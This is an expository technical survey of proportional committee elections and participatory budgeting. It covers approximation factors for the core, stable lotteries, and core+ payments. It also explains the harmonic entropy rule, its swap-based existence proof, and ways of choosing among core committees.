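*Approximately Stable Committee Selection* (Jiang, Munagala and Wang, 2019) proves that a coalition-size factor of 32 is always enough. The result holds for any project costs and any voter rankings of sets of projects, as long as adding a project to a set never makes a voter like that set less.

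Their proof starts from stable lotteries, which Cheng, Jiang, Munagala and Wang had introduced. A lottery over committees is stable if, for each T, the expected number of voters who prefer T to the committee drawn is less than n·cost(T)/b. The six-voter election has a stable lottery even though its core is empty. The lottery tosses a coin to decide which trio gets two seats, then fills each trio's seats at random from its own candidates. The expected number of voters who prefer c to the committee drawn is 2/3, which is below the threshold of 2.

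One can prove that such lotteries exist using a game in which a defender picks a committee and an attacker picks a proposal T. The attacker's score is the number of voters who prefer T to the committee, minus the number T requires. By the minimax theorem, the defender has a lottery that withstands every T if, for each lottery over proposals, the defender could find a good committee after seeing that lottery. This is much easier, because the defender can build the committee from the proposals the attacker is likely to make.

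Cheng and colleagues found exactly stable lotteries this way for approvals and for rankings of equal-cost candidates. Jiang and colleagues handle all monotone preferences by doubling the number of voters that T requires. Proposals that cost more than half the budget then need more than n voters, so the attacker can drop them. Suppose the attacker's proposals cost a fraction β of the budget on average. The defender divides each proposal's probability in the attacker's lottery by 2β, caps the result at 1, and includes the proposal with that probability. The defender can draw the proposals so that all but at most one fit within half the budget, and that one costs at most the other half. A voter prefers the attacker's draw only if the defender included none of the proposals that the voter likes at least as much. This happens with probability below 2β, so on average fewer than 2βn voters prefer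 the attacker's draw, as required.

To get a single committee, Jiang and colleagues round the lottery repeatedly:

1. Take a lottery over committees that cost at most half the budget. For any voter, the committee drawn has at least a 3/4 chance of being outside the worst quarter of the lottery in that voter's ranking. So some committee is outside the worst quarter for at least 3/4 of the voters at once. Elect it and set those voters aside.
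2. Repeat for the remaining voters, at most a quarter of the electorate, with a quarter of the budget. Keep halving the budget until no voters are left. The committees together cost at most b/2 + b/4 + ... = b.

Let r = n·cost(T)/b be the number of voters that T needs in the exact core. In the first round, fewer than 4r voters on average prefer T to the committee drawn. One factor of 2 comes from the lottery being only approximately stable, and the other from using half the budget. A voter set aside in this round who prefers T to the elected committee must prefer T to at least a quarter of the lottery, and fewer than 4 × 4r = 16r voters can do so. The second round has a quarter of the voters and half as much money, so its bound is 8r. The third round's bound is 4r, and the sum 16r + 8r + 4r + ... is 32r. Exactly stable lotteries remove a factor of 2, which reduces the approximation factor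 to 16 for approvals.

The best known factor for general monotone preferences is 6.24, proved in *Ordinal Lindahl Equilibrium for Voting* (Song and Nguyen, 2026). The paper replaces the lottery with a form of Lindahl equilibrium that uses only rankings and gives voters random incomes. As an intermediate step, it shows that some single outcome achieves a factor of 2, counting only objections from a particular 63% of the voters. Including the other voters raises the factor to 6.24.

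No method can guarantee a factor below 2 in general. Jiang and colleagues show this by arranging voters and candidates in groups around a circle. Each voter likes their own group's candidates best, then the next group's, and so on, with a further cycle inside each group. With ten groups of 100 voters and nine seats, some group has no seat while the next has at most one. At least 198 voters in those two groups then agree on a candidate they would rather have, which is 1.78 times the roughly 111 voters needed for a seat. This ratio approaches 2 as the groups become larger and more numerous. They conjecture that 2 is the best achievable factor for all monotone preferences.

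### What the approval factors are still good for

For approval committees, Peters and Skowron (2019), in *Proportionality and the Limits of Welfarism*, showed that PAV achieves a utility factor of 2 with no extra candidate. The swapping argument behind EJR gives a short proof. If W is a PAV committee, adding any losing candidate would raise the score by less than n/k, and each supporter i of that candidate contributes 1/(u_i(W) + 1) to the increase. Suppose S is large enough to claim T, meaning |T|·n/k ≤ |S|. Summed over the losers in T, the contributions of S's members total less than |T|·n/k, and so less than |S|. Some member i therefore contributes less than 1, so T contains at most u_i(W) losers that i approves. T also contains at most u_i(W) winners that i approves, so u_i(T) ≤ 2u_i(W).

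PAV can fail by much less than this. Becker, Greger and Peters (2026), in *Core Existence in Approval-Based Committee Elections with up to Seven Voter Types*, give an election with three voters and 18 seats in which PAV gives two of the voters ten representatives each when they could have had eleven. However, PAV has no constant guarantee on coalition size. Jiang and colleagues cite examples where its factor grows like √k. Peters and Skowron also showed that MES achieves a utility factor that grows with log k.

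Gao, Sun and Vondrák (2025), in *Computation of Approximately Stable Committees in Approval-based Elections*, cut the factor on coalition size from 16 to 3.651 and gave a randomised polynomial-time algorithm. The algorithm computes a Lindahl equilibrium, at least doubles its fractions, and rounds them at random so that each voter's number of representatives stays close to its average. Voters who end up at least as well off as in the equilibrium can add little to a blocking coalition, and the algorithm starts again with the rest. Becker and colleagues report that Lin and Wang have since proved a factor of 2 for the sequential Phragmén rule. Under that rule, voters earn money at a steady rate, and a candidate wins a seat as soon as their supporters can pay for it.

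In approval committee elections, the exact core is never empty, and a polynomial-time algorithm finds a committee in it. The approximation factors 16 and 3.651 are therefore no longer needed to show that a good committee exists, and are mainly of historical interest. The bounds for PAV, MES and Phragmén are still useful because they describe particular rules. A city that already uses MES, or an association that wants a rule it can explain in two sentences, may reasonably keep its rule and want to know how far from the core the outcomes can be.

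### Budgets with additive utilities

Approximations are still needed for indivisible projects because the exact core can be empty. The coalition-size factor of 6.24 applies, as additive utilities are monotone. *The (Computational) Social Choice Take on Indivisible Participatory Budgeting* (2023) gives MES a utility factor of 4·log(2·u_max/u_min) with one extra candidate, where u_max and u_min are the largest and smallest positive utilities that any voter can get from an affordable outcome. This bound is reasonable when voters score projects from 1 to 5, but too weak to be useful if some projects matter a thousand times more than others.

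Munagala, Shen and colleagues removed that dependence by proving that a factor of 9.27 is always achievable for additive utilities, whatever the projects cost. Their method starts from a Lindahl equilibrium, rounds it at random, and repeats the process for voters who lose too much in the rounding, much as Jiang and colleagues do with lotteries. They had no efficient way to compute the equilibrium at the time, so their polynomial-time version has a factor of 15.2. Kroer and Peters's program may now remove that obstacle.

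Munagala and colleagues also cover submodular utilities, under which a project adds less when a voter already has more, as with a second swimming pool in the same district. They prove a factor of 67.37 for these utilities and give an example in which 1.015 is impossible. If projects can complement each other, so that a bridge is worthless without its access road, no utility factor can be guaranteed, even one that grows with the number of voters and projects. The coalition-size guarantee of 6.24 still holds, which is a strong reason to prefer it when a ballot contains projects that depend on one another. Both kinds of guarantee are still weak promises to residents. A utility factor of 9.27, for example, allows a group to miss out on an eightfold improvement that its own share of the budget would have bought.

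## Why approval-based committees always have a core outcome

Before September 2026, proofs that a core committee exists covered only small or specially structured elections. Peters had proved it for elections with up to eight seats or up to 15 candidates. Becker, Greger and Peters added elections with up to seven distinct ballots in May 2026, and Goel, Jiang and Zhou added those with up to eight voters. In September, Becker and colleagues proved that every approval-based committee election has a core committee. They construct a voting rule whose winning committee always comes with a set of payments, and any committee with such payments is in the core.

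### Payments that rule out a blocking coalition

Each voter gets one unit of money. For a committee W, voter i pays some of it to approved winners and keeps the rest as a reserve, r_i. With q = n/k as before, the payments must meet four conditions:

1. Each voter's payments and reserve add up to 1.
2. No voter pays any winner more than he or she keeps in reserve.
3. The supporters of each losing candidate together hold less than q in reserve.
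4. Each winner receives at most q.

To see why such payments put W in the core, suppose that a coalition S blocks W with a proposal T. Let each member i of S pay every winner in T the amount i already pays that winner, and pay r_i to each new candidate in T whom i approves.

Because T contains more of i's approved candidates than W does, one can pair each approved winner missing from T with a different new candidate in T and still have at least one new candidate left over. By condition 2, each new candidate gets at least as much from i as the winner it replaces, and the one left over gets r_i. So i pays at least 1 for T, and the coalition pays at least |S|. But conditions 3 and 4 limit each candidate in T to at most q, and each new one to less than q. The total is therefore less than q·|T|, so |S| < q·|T| and the coalition could not afford T.

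PAV comes close to providing such payments. If each voter with u representatives splits the unit into u + 1 equal parts, one for each representative and one for the reserve, every PAV committee meets the first three conditions, but the fourth can fail. In the four-voter example, the quota is 1/2 and PAV may elect W = {c1, c2, c5, ..., c10}. Voters v1 and v2 each pay 1/3 to c1 and 1/3 to c2, so each of these candidates receives 2/3, which exceeds the quota.

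No other payments can rescue W. Condition 4 lets c1 and c2 take at most one of the two units that v1 and v2 hold between them, so one of these voters must keep at least 1/2. That voter is the only supporter of c3 or c4, which violates condition 3. Replacing c10 with c3 solves the problem, as these payments show:

| Voter | Reserve | c1 | c2 | c3 | Each of c5 to c9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | 3/10 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 3/10 | 0 |
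| v2 | 2/5 | 3/10 | 3/10 | 0 | 0 |
| v3 and v4 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |

Now c1 and c2 receive exactly 1/2 each. The only supporter of c4 holds 2/5, and the two supporters of c10 hold 1/3 together.

Becker and colleagues call the existence of such payments core+. By linear programming duality, such payments exist exactly when no coalition can block W, even if voters may join with a fraction of their weight and propose fractions of candidates. Core+ is stricter than the core. Suppose two voters fill two seats, one approving a and c and the other b and c. The committee {a, b} is in the core because no two candidates give both voters two representatives. It fails core+ because the voters can each contribute half their weight, which together is enough to claim c, whom both approve. In terms of payments, each voter must keep at least 1/2, so the supporters of c hold a full quota.

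The stricter condition can be checked in polynomial time with a linear program, which either finds valid payments or shows that none exist, whereas checking core membership is coNP-complete. An election office could publish the payments with the result, and anyone could verify the sums.

### Harmonic entropy

PAV's payments violate condition 4 because they are always equal. Becker and colleagues instead look for payments that are as equal as the condition allows. They measure equality with a function F, which they designed so that the argument for PAV still works and which they call harmonic entropy.

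F is built on a redistribution step. Take the list of a voter's reserve and payments, and make room for one more entry by cutting only the largest ones. Every entry above some level t falls to t, with t chosen so that the money released is exactly t, and this money becomes the new entry. Starting from (1/2, 1/3, 1/6):

- The first step cuts 1/2 and 1/3 to 5/18, which releases 5/18 for the new entry.
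- The second cuts the three entries of 5/18 to 5/24 and adds another 5/24.
- The third leaves six equal entries of 1/6.

For d equal entries, F is 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/(d − 1), the PAV contribution of a voter with d − 1 representatives. For any other list, the definition makes each step raise F by the largest entry before the step. Six equal entries have F = 137/60, so

F(1/2, 1/3, 1/6) = 137/60 − 1/2 − 5/18 − 5/24 = 467/360 ≈ 1.30.

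Three equal entries would have scored 1.5.

A committee's score is the highest total F that voters can reach with payments meeting conditions 1, 2 and 4. The harmonic entropy rule elects the committee with the highest score. In the four-voter example, W and the repaired committee tie under PAV at 7.9. Under the new rule, W scores only about 7.57, because v1 and v2 can pay c1 and c2 only 1/4 each. The payments in the table show that the repaired committee scores at least 7.78.

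### The swap argument

The score is defined without condition 3, so the proof must show that the winning committee meets it. Suppose W has the highest score, but under its best payments the supporters of some losing candidate c hold R ≥ q in reserve.

1. Add c to the committee. Each supporter applies the redistribution step, and the new entry becomes a payment to c. By condition 2 the largest entry is the reserve, so each supporter's F rises by r_i and the total rises by R.
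2. This may give c more than q. If so, mix the new payments with the old ones, giving the new ones a weight of q/R. Then c receives at most q. Because F is concave, the score still rises by at least q = n/k.
3. There are now k + 1 winners. Start from the best payments for this larger committee, choosing those with the smallest total reserve if there is a tie. Let voters pour their reserves into approved winners that have less than q, until no such winner has a supporter with money left.
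4. The voters have n units in total, so some winner d now has at most n/(k + 1). This is less than q, so the supporters of d have emptied their reserves.
5. Remove d, and let each supporter keep the money they gave d as a new reserve. This exactly reverses a redistribution step, so each supporter's F falls by the amount they had paid d. The total loss is at most n/(k + 1).

Together, the addition and removal raise the score by at least n/k − n/(k + 1) = n/(k(k + 1)). This contradicts the assumption that W had the highest score, so W meets condition 3 and satisfies core+.

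In the four-voter example, v1 keeps 1/2 in reserve under W, exactly the quota needed for c3. Adding c3 raises the score by at least 1/2, and removing c10 lowers it by 1/3.

### Computing a core committee

The swap argument works for any committee where no single swap raises the score by n/(k(k + 1)) or more, so it does not require finding the committee with the highest score, which is NP-hard. Becker and colleagues start with any committee and make swaps that gain at least half this amount until none remain. Since the score cannot exceed n·(1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/k), the search for a ten-seat committee ends after at most about 640 swaps, however many voters there are.

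Each score comes from a large linear program. With 1,000 voters and ten seats, the general bound is on the order of 20 million variables, and with 50 candidates each round may compare 400 swaps. Merging voters with identical ballots would help, but the algorithm as stated is more useful as evidence that the problem is tractable than as a practical tool for a city.

The result also holds for the smaller Droop quota, n/(k + 1), if a coalition must have strictly more than its quota. With 100 voters and nine seats, this lets 11 voters claim a seat, whereas the Hare quota requires 12. Without the strict inequality, the result would fail when two voters want different candidates for a single seat. Each voter is exactly one Droop quota, so either could block the other's choice. Local search finds a Droop core committee in polynomial time, but it is not known whether local search can do the same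 for the exact Droop version of core+.

The ABCVotingLean project has verified the existence theorem for the Hare quota in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra found the voting rule and the proof in a long interactive session, in which the authors repeatedly asked for better bounds and suggested aiming for core+. The authors then checked, rewrote and extended the work. *The Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections*, an entry in a set of open problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, reports Peters's view that the team would probably not have found the proof without Astra, but that Astra could not have solved the problem from a simple prompt.

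### Project costs and additive utilities

The exact core can be empty when voters give projects different values. In *Core Up-To-One for Participatory Budgeting with Additive Utilities*, Skowron (2026) adapts harmonic entropy to this setting and proves that an outcome in the core up to one always exists, whatever the projects cost. He scales each voter's utilities so that no project is worth more than 1. A coalition can then block only if every member gains at least 1.

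Each project c now has its own quota, q_c = n·cost(c)/b, the number of voters whose budget shares would cover its cost. Voter i pays at most r_i·u_i(c) for a funded project, so the voter's reserve r_i limits the price per unit of utility. For an unfunded project, the sum of r_i·u_i(c) over all voters must be less than q_c. If a proposal T would raise voter i's utility by g, then T costs i at least 1 − r_i + r_i·g at these prices. When g is at least 1, this cost is at least 1 and the earlier proof still works. When g is smaller, the bound can fall below 1, so the theorem needs the allowance.

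The number of projects is no longer fixed, so the score subtracts n/b for every dollar spent. If a set of projects exceeds the budget, removing one of them always reduces the penalty by more than it reduces the entropy. The set with the highest score therefore stays within the budget.

In the six-voter election with cyclic preferences, the scaled values are 1, 1/2 and 0. When the first trio gets only a, two of its members would each gain 1/2 from replacing a with c, but this swap no longer counts as an objection.

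For approval ballots, the theorem implies that an exact core outcome exists when each voter's utility is the number of funded projects they approve, even if projects have different costs. Every gain in utility is then at least 1, so the core up to one is the same as the exact core. The core can be empty, however, if voters value projects at their cost.

For other utilities, the allowance can be large. Suppose a group's members each value a new school at 1 and each of 40 park benches at 0.02. Even if the group's share would pay for all the benches and the city funds nothing they want, they have no claim to the benches, because the benches' total value of 0.8 is less than the school's. In *Robust Proportionality Axioms for Additive Utilities*, Skowron uses a stricter allowance, equal to the value of one unfunded project in the group's proposal, or 0.02 here. He defines a version of core+ that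 implies this stricter condition and that a linear program can check, but he does not prove that an outcome satisfying it always exists.

Skowron's existence proof does not give an efficient algorithm. *Strengthening Proportionality in Participatory Budgeting with Additive Utilities* gives a polynomial-time rule that satisfies FJR up to one project for the same costs and utilities.

### Choosing among core committees

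An election can have many core committees, and some are much better than others. Becker and colleagues describe an election with 13 voters and two seats, so the quota is 6.5. Five voters approve a and b, five approve a and c, and three approve only d. All six possible committees are in the core. A coalition can claim one seat only if it has at least seven voters who have no representative and approve a common candidate, and no committee leaves seven such voters. A coalition claiming both seats would need all 13 voters, and no other committee would make all of them better off. The table omits {a, c} and {c, d} because they are the same as {a, b} and {b, d} with b and c swapped.

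| Committee | Representatives of each ab, ac and d voter | Core+ | Priceable | Voters missing from the closest objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, d | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | No | 6.5 |
| a, b | 2, 1, 0 | Yes | Yes | 3.5 |
| b, c | 1, 1, 0 | Yes | Yes | 3.5 |
| b, d | 1, 0, 1 | No | No | 1.5 |

The harmonic entropy rule elects {a, d}, which represents everyone but is not priceable. A committee is priceable if, when all voters have equal budgets, there is a price p such that each winner's supporters pay exactly p in total for that winner and no loser's supporters have more than p left. Suppose each voter has a budget of 1. The three d voters can pay at most 3 for d, so p is at most 3. The other ten voters then spend at most 3 on a and have at least 7 left, but the supporters of b and c may keep at most 3 per candidate, or 6 in total, so no price works. The Method of Equal Shares (MES) always produces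 priceable committees, so a city that wants to explain its result through equal purchasing power may prefer it.

Core+ also allows {b, c}, although replacing c with a would help five voters and hurt nobody. The highest-scoring committee under the harmonic entropy rule is always Pareto optimal, meaning that no other committee helps some voters without hurting others. Local search cannot guarantee this. Becker and colleagues cite a proof by Dong that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee Pareto optimality together with even JR. Whether Pareto optimality and priceability are always compatible is still open.

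Skowron gives a more extreme example of waste, with 1,000 voters, 20 seats and three groups of ten candidates, A, B and C. 500 voters approve A and B, 499 approve only A, and one approves everybody. The committee consisting of A and C is in the core, although only one voter approves anyone in C. The 500 can claim ten seats on their own but already have ten representatives, and the 499 will not join them because all their candidates have won. This committee even satisfies core+. Skowron's strong EJR+ up to one, which MES satisfies, rules it out because the seats won by A should count partly against the 499's share, which leaves the 500 with a claim to part of B.

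One way to choose a committee is to prefer those furthest from being blocked. *Exact Sizewise Least Cores for Candidate-Disjoint Approval Chains* (2026) measures this margin as a share of the electorate, and the last column of the table gives it as a number of voters. This criterion favours {a, d}, which would stay in the core even if several voters changed their ballots.

Another option is to leave seats empty at first. A committee is affordable if each winner's supporters can pay the full quota from their unit budgets. In the 13-voter election, only candidate a has enough supporters, so {a} is the largest affordable committee. *Beyond the Limits of Welfarism* (Baychkov, 2026) reports that Aziz and Vollen combined core+ with affordability in October 2026 and gave a polynomial-time version that uses local search.

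Baychkov studies a simpler rule that maximises the PAV score minus n/k for each seat filled. Its committees are affordable and satisfy EJR+, but they are not always in the core. In the four-voter example, it elects c1, c2 and four of the candidates whom v3 and v4 approve, and v1 and v2 can block this committee unless c3 or c4 fills one of the two empty seats. In the 13-voter election, it elects only a, leaving the city to fill the other seat. That seat goes to b or c if the city chooses the candidate with the most approvals, and to d if it chooses the one who represents the most unrepresented voters.
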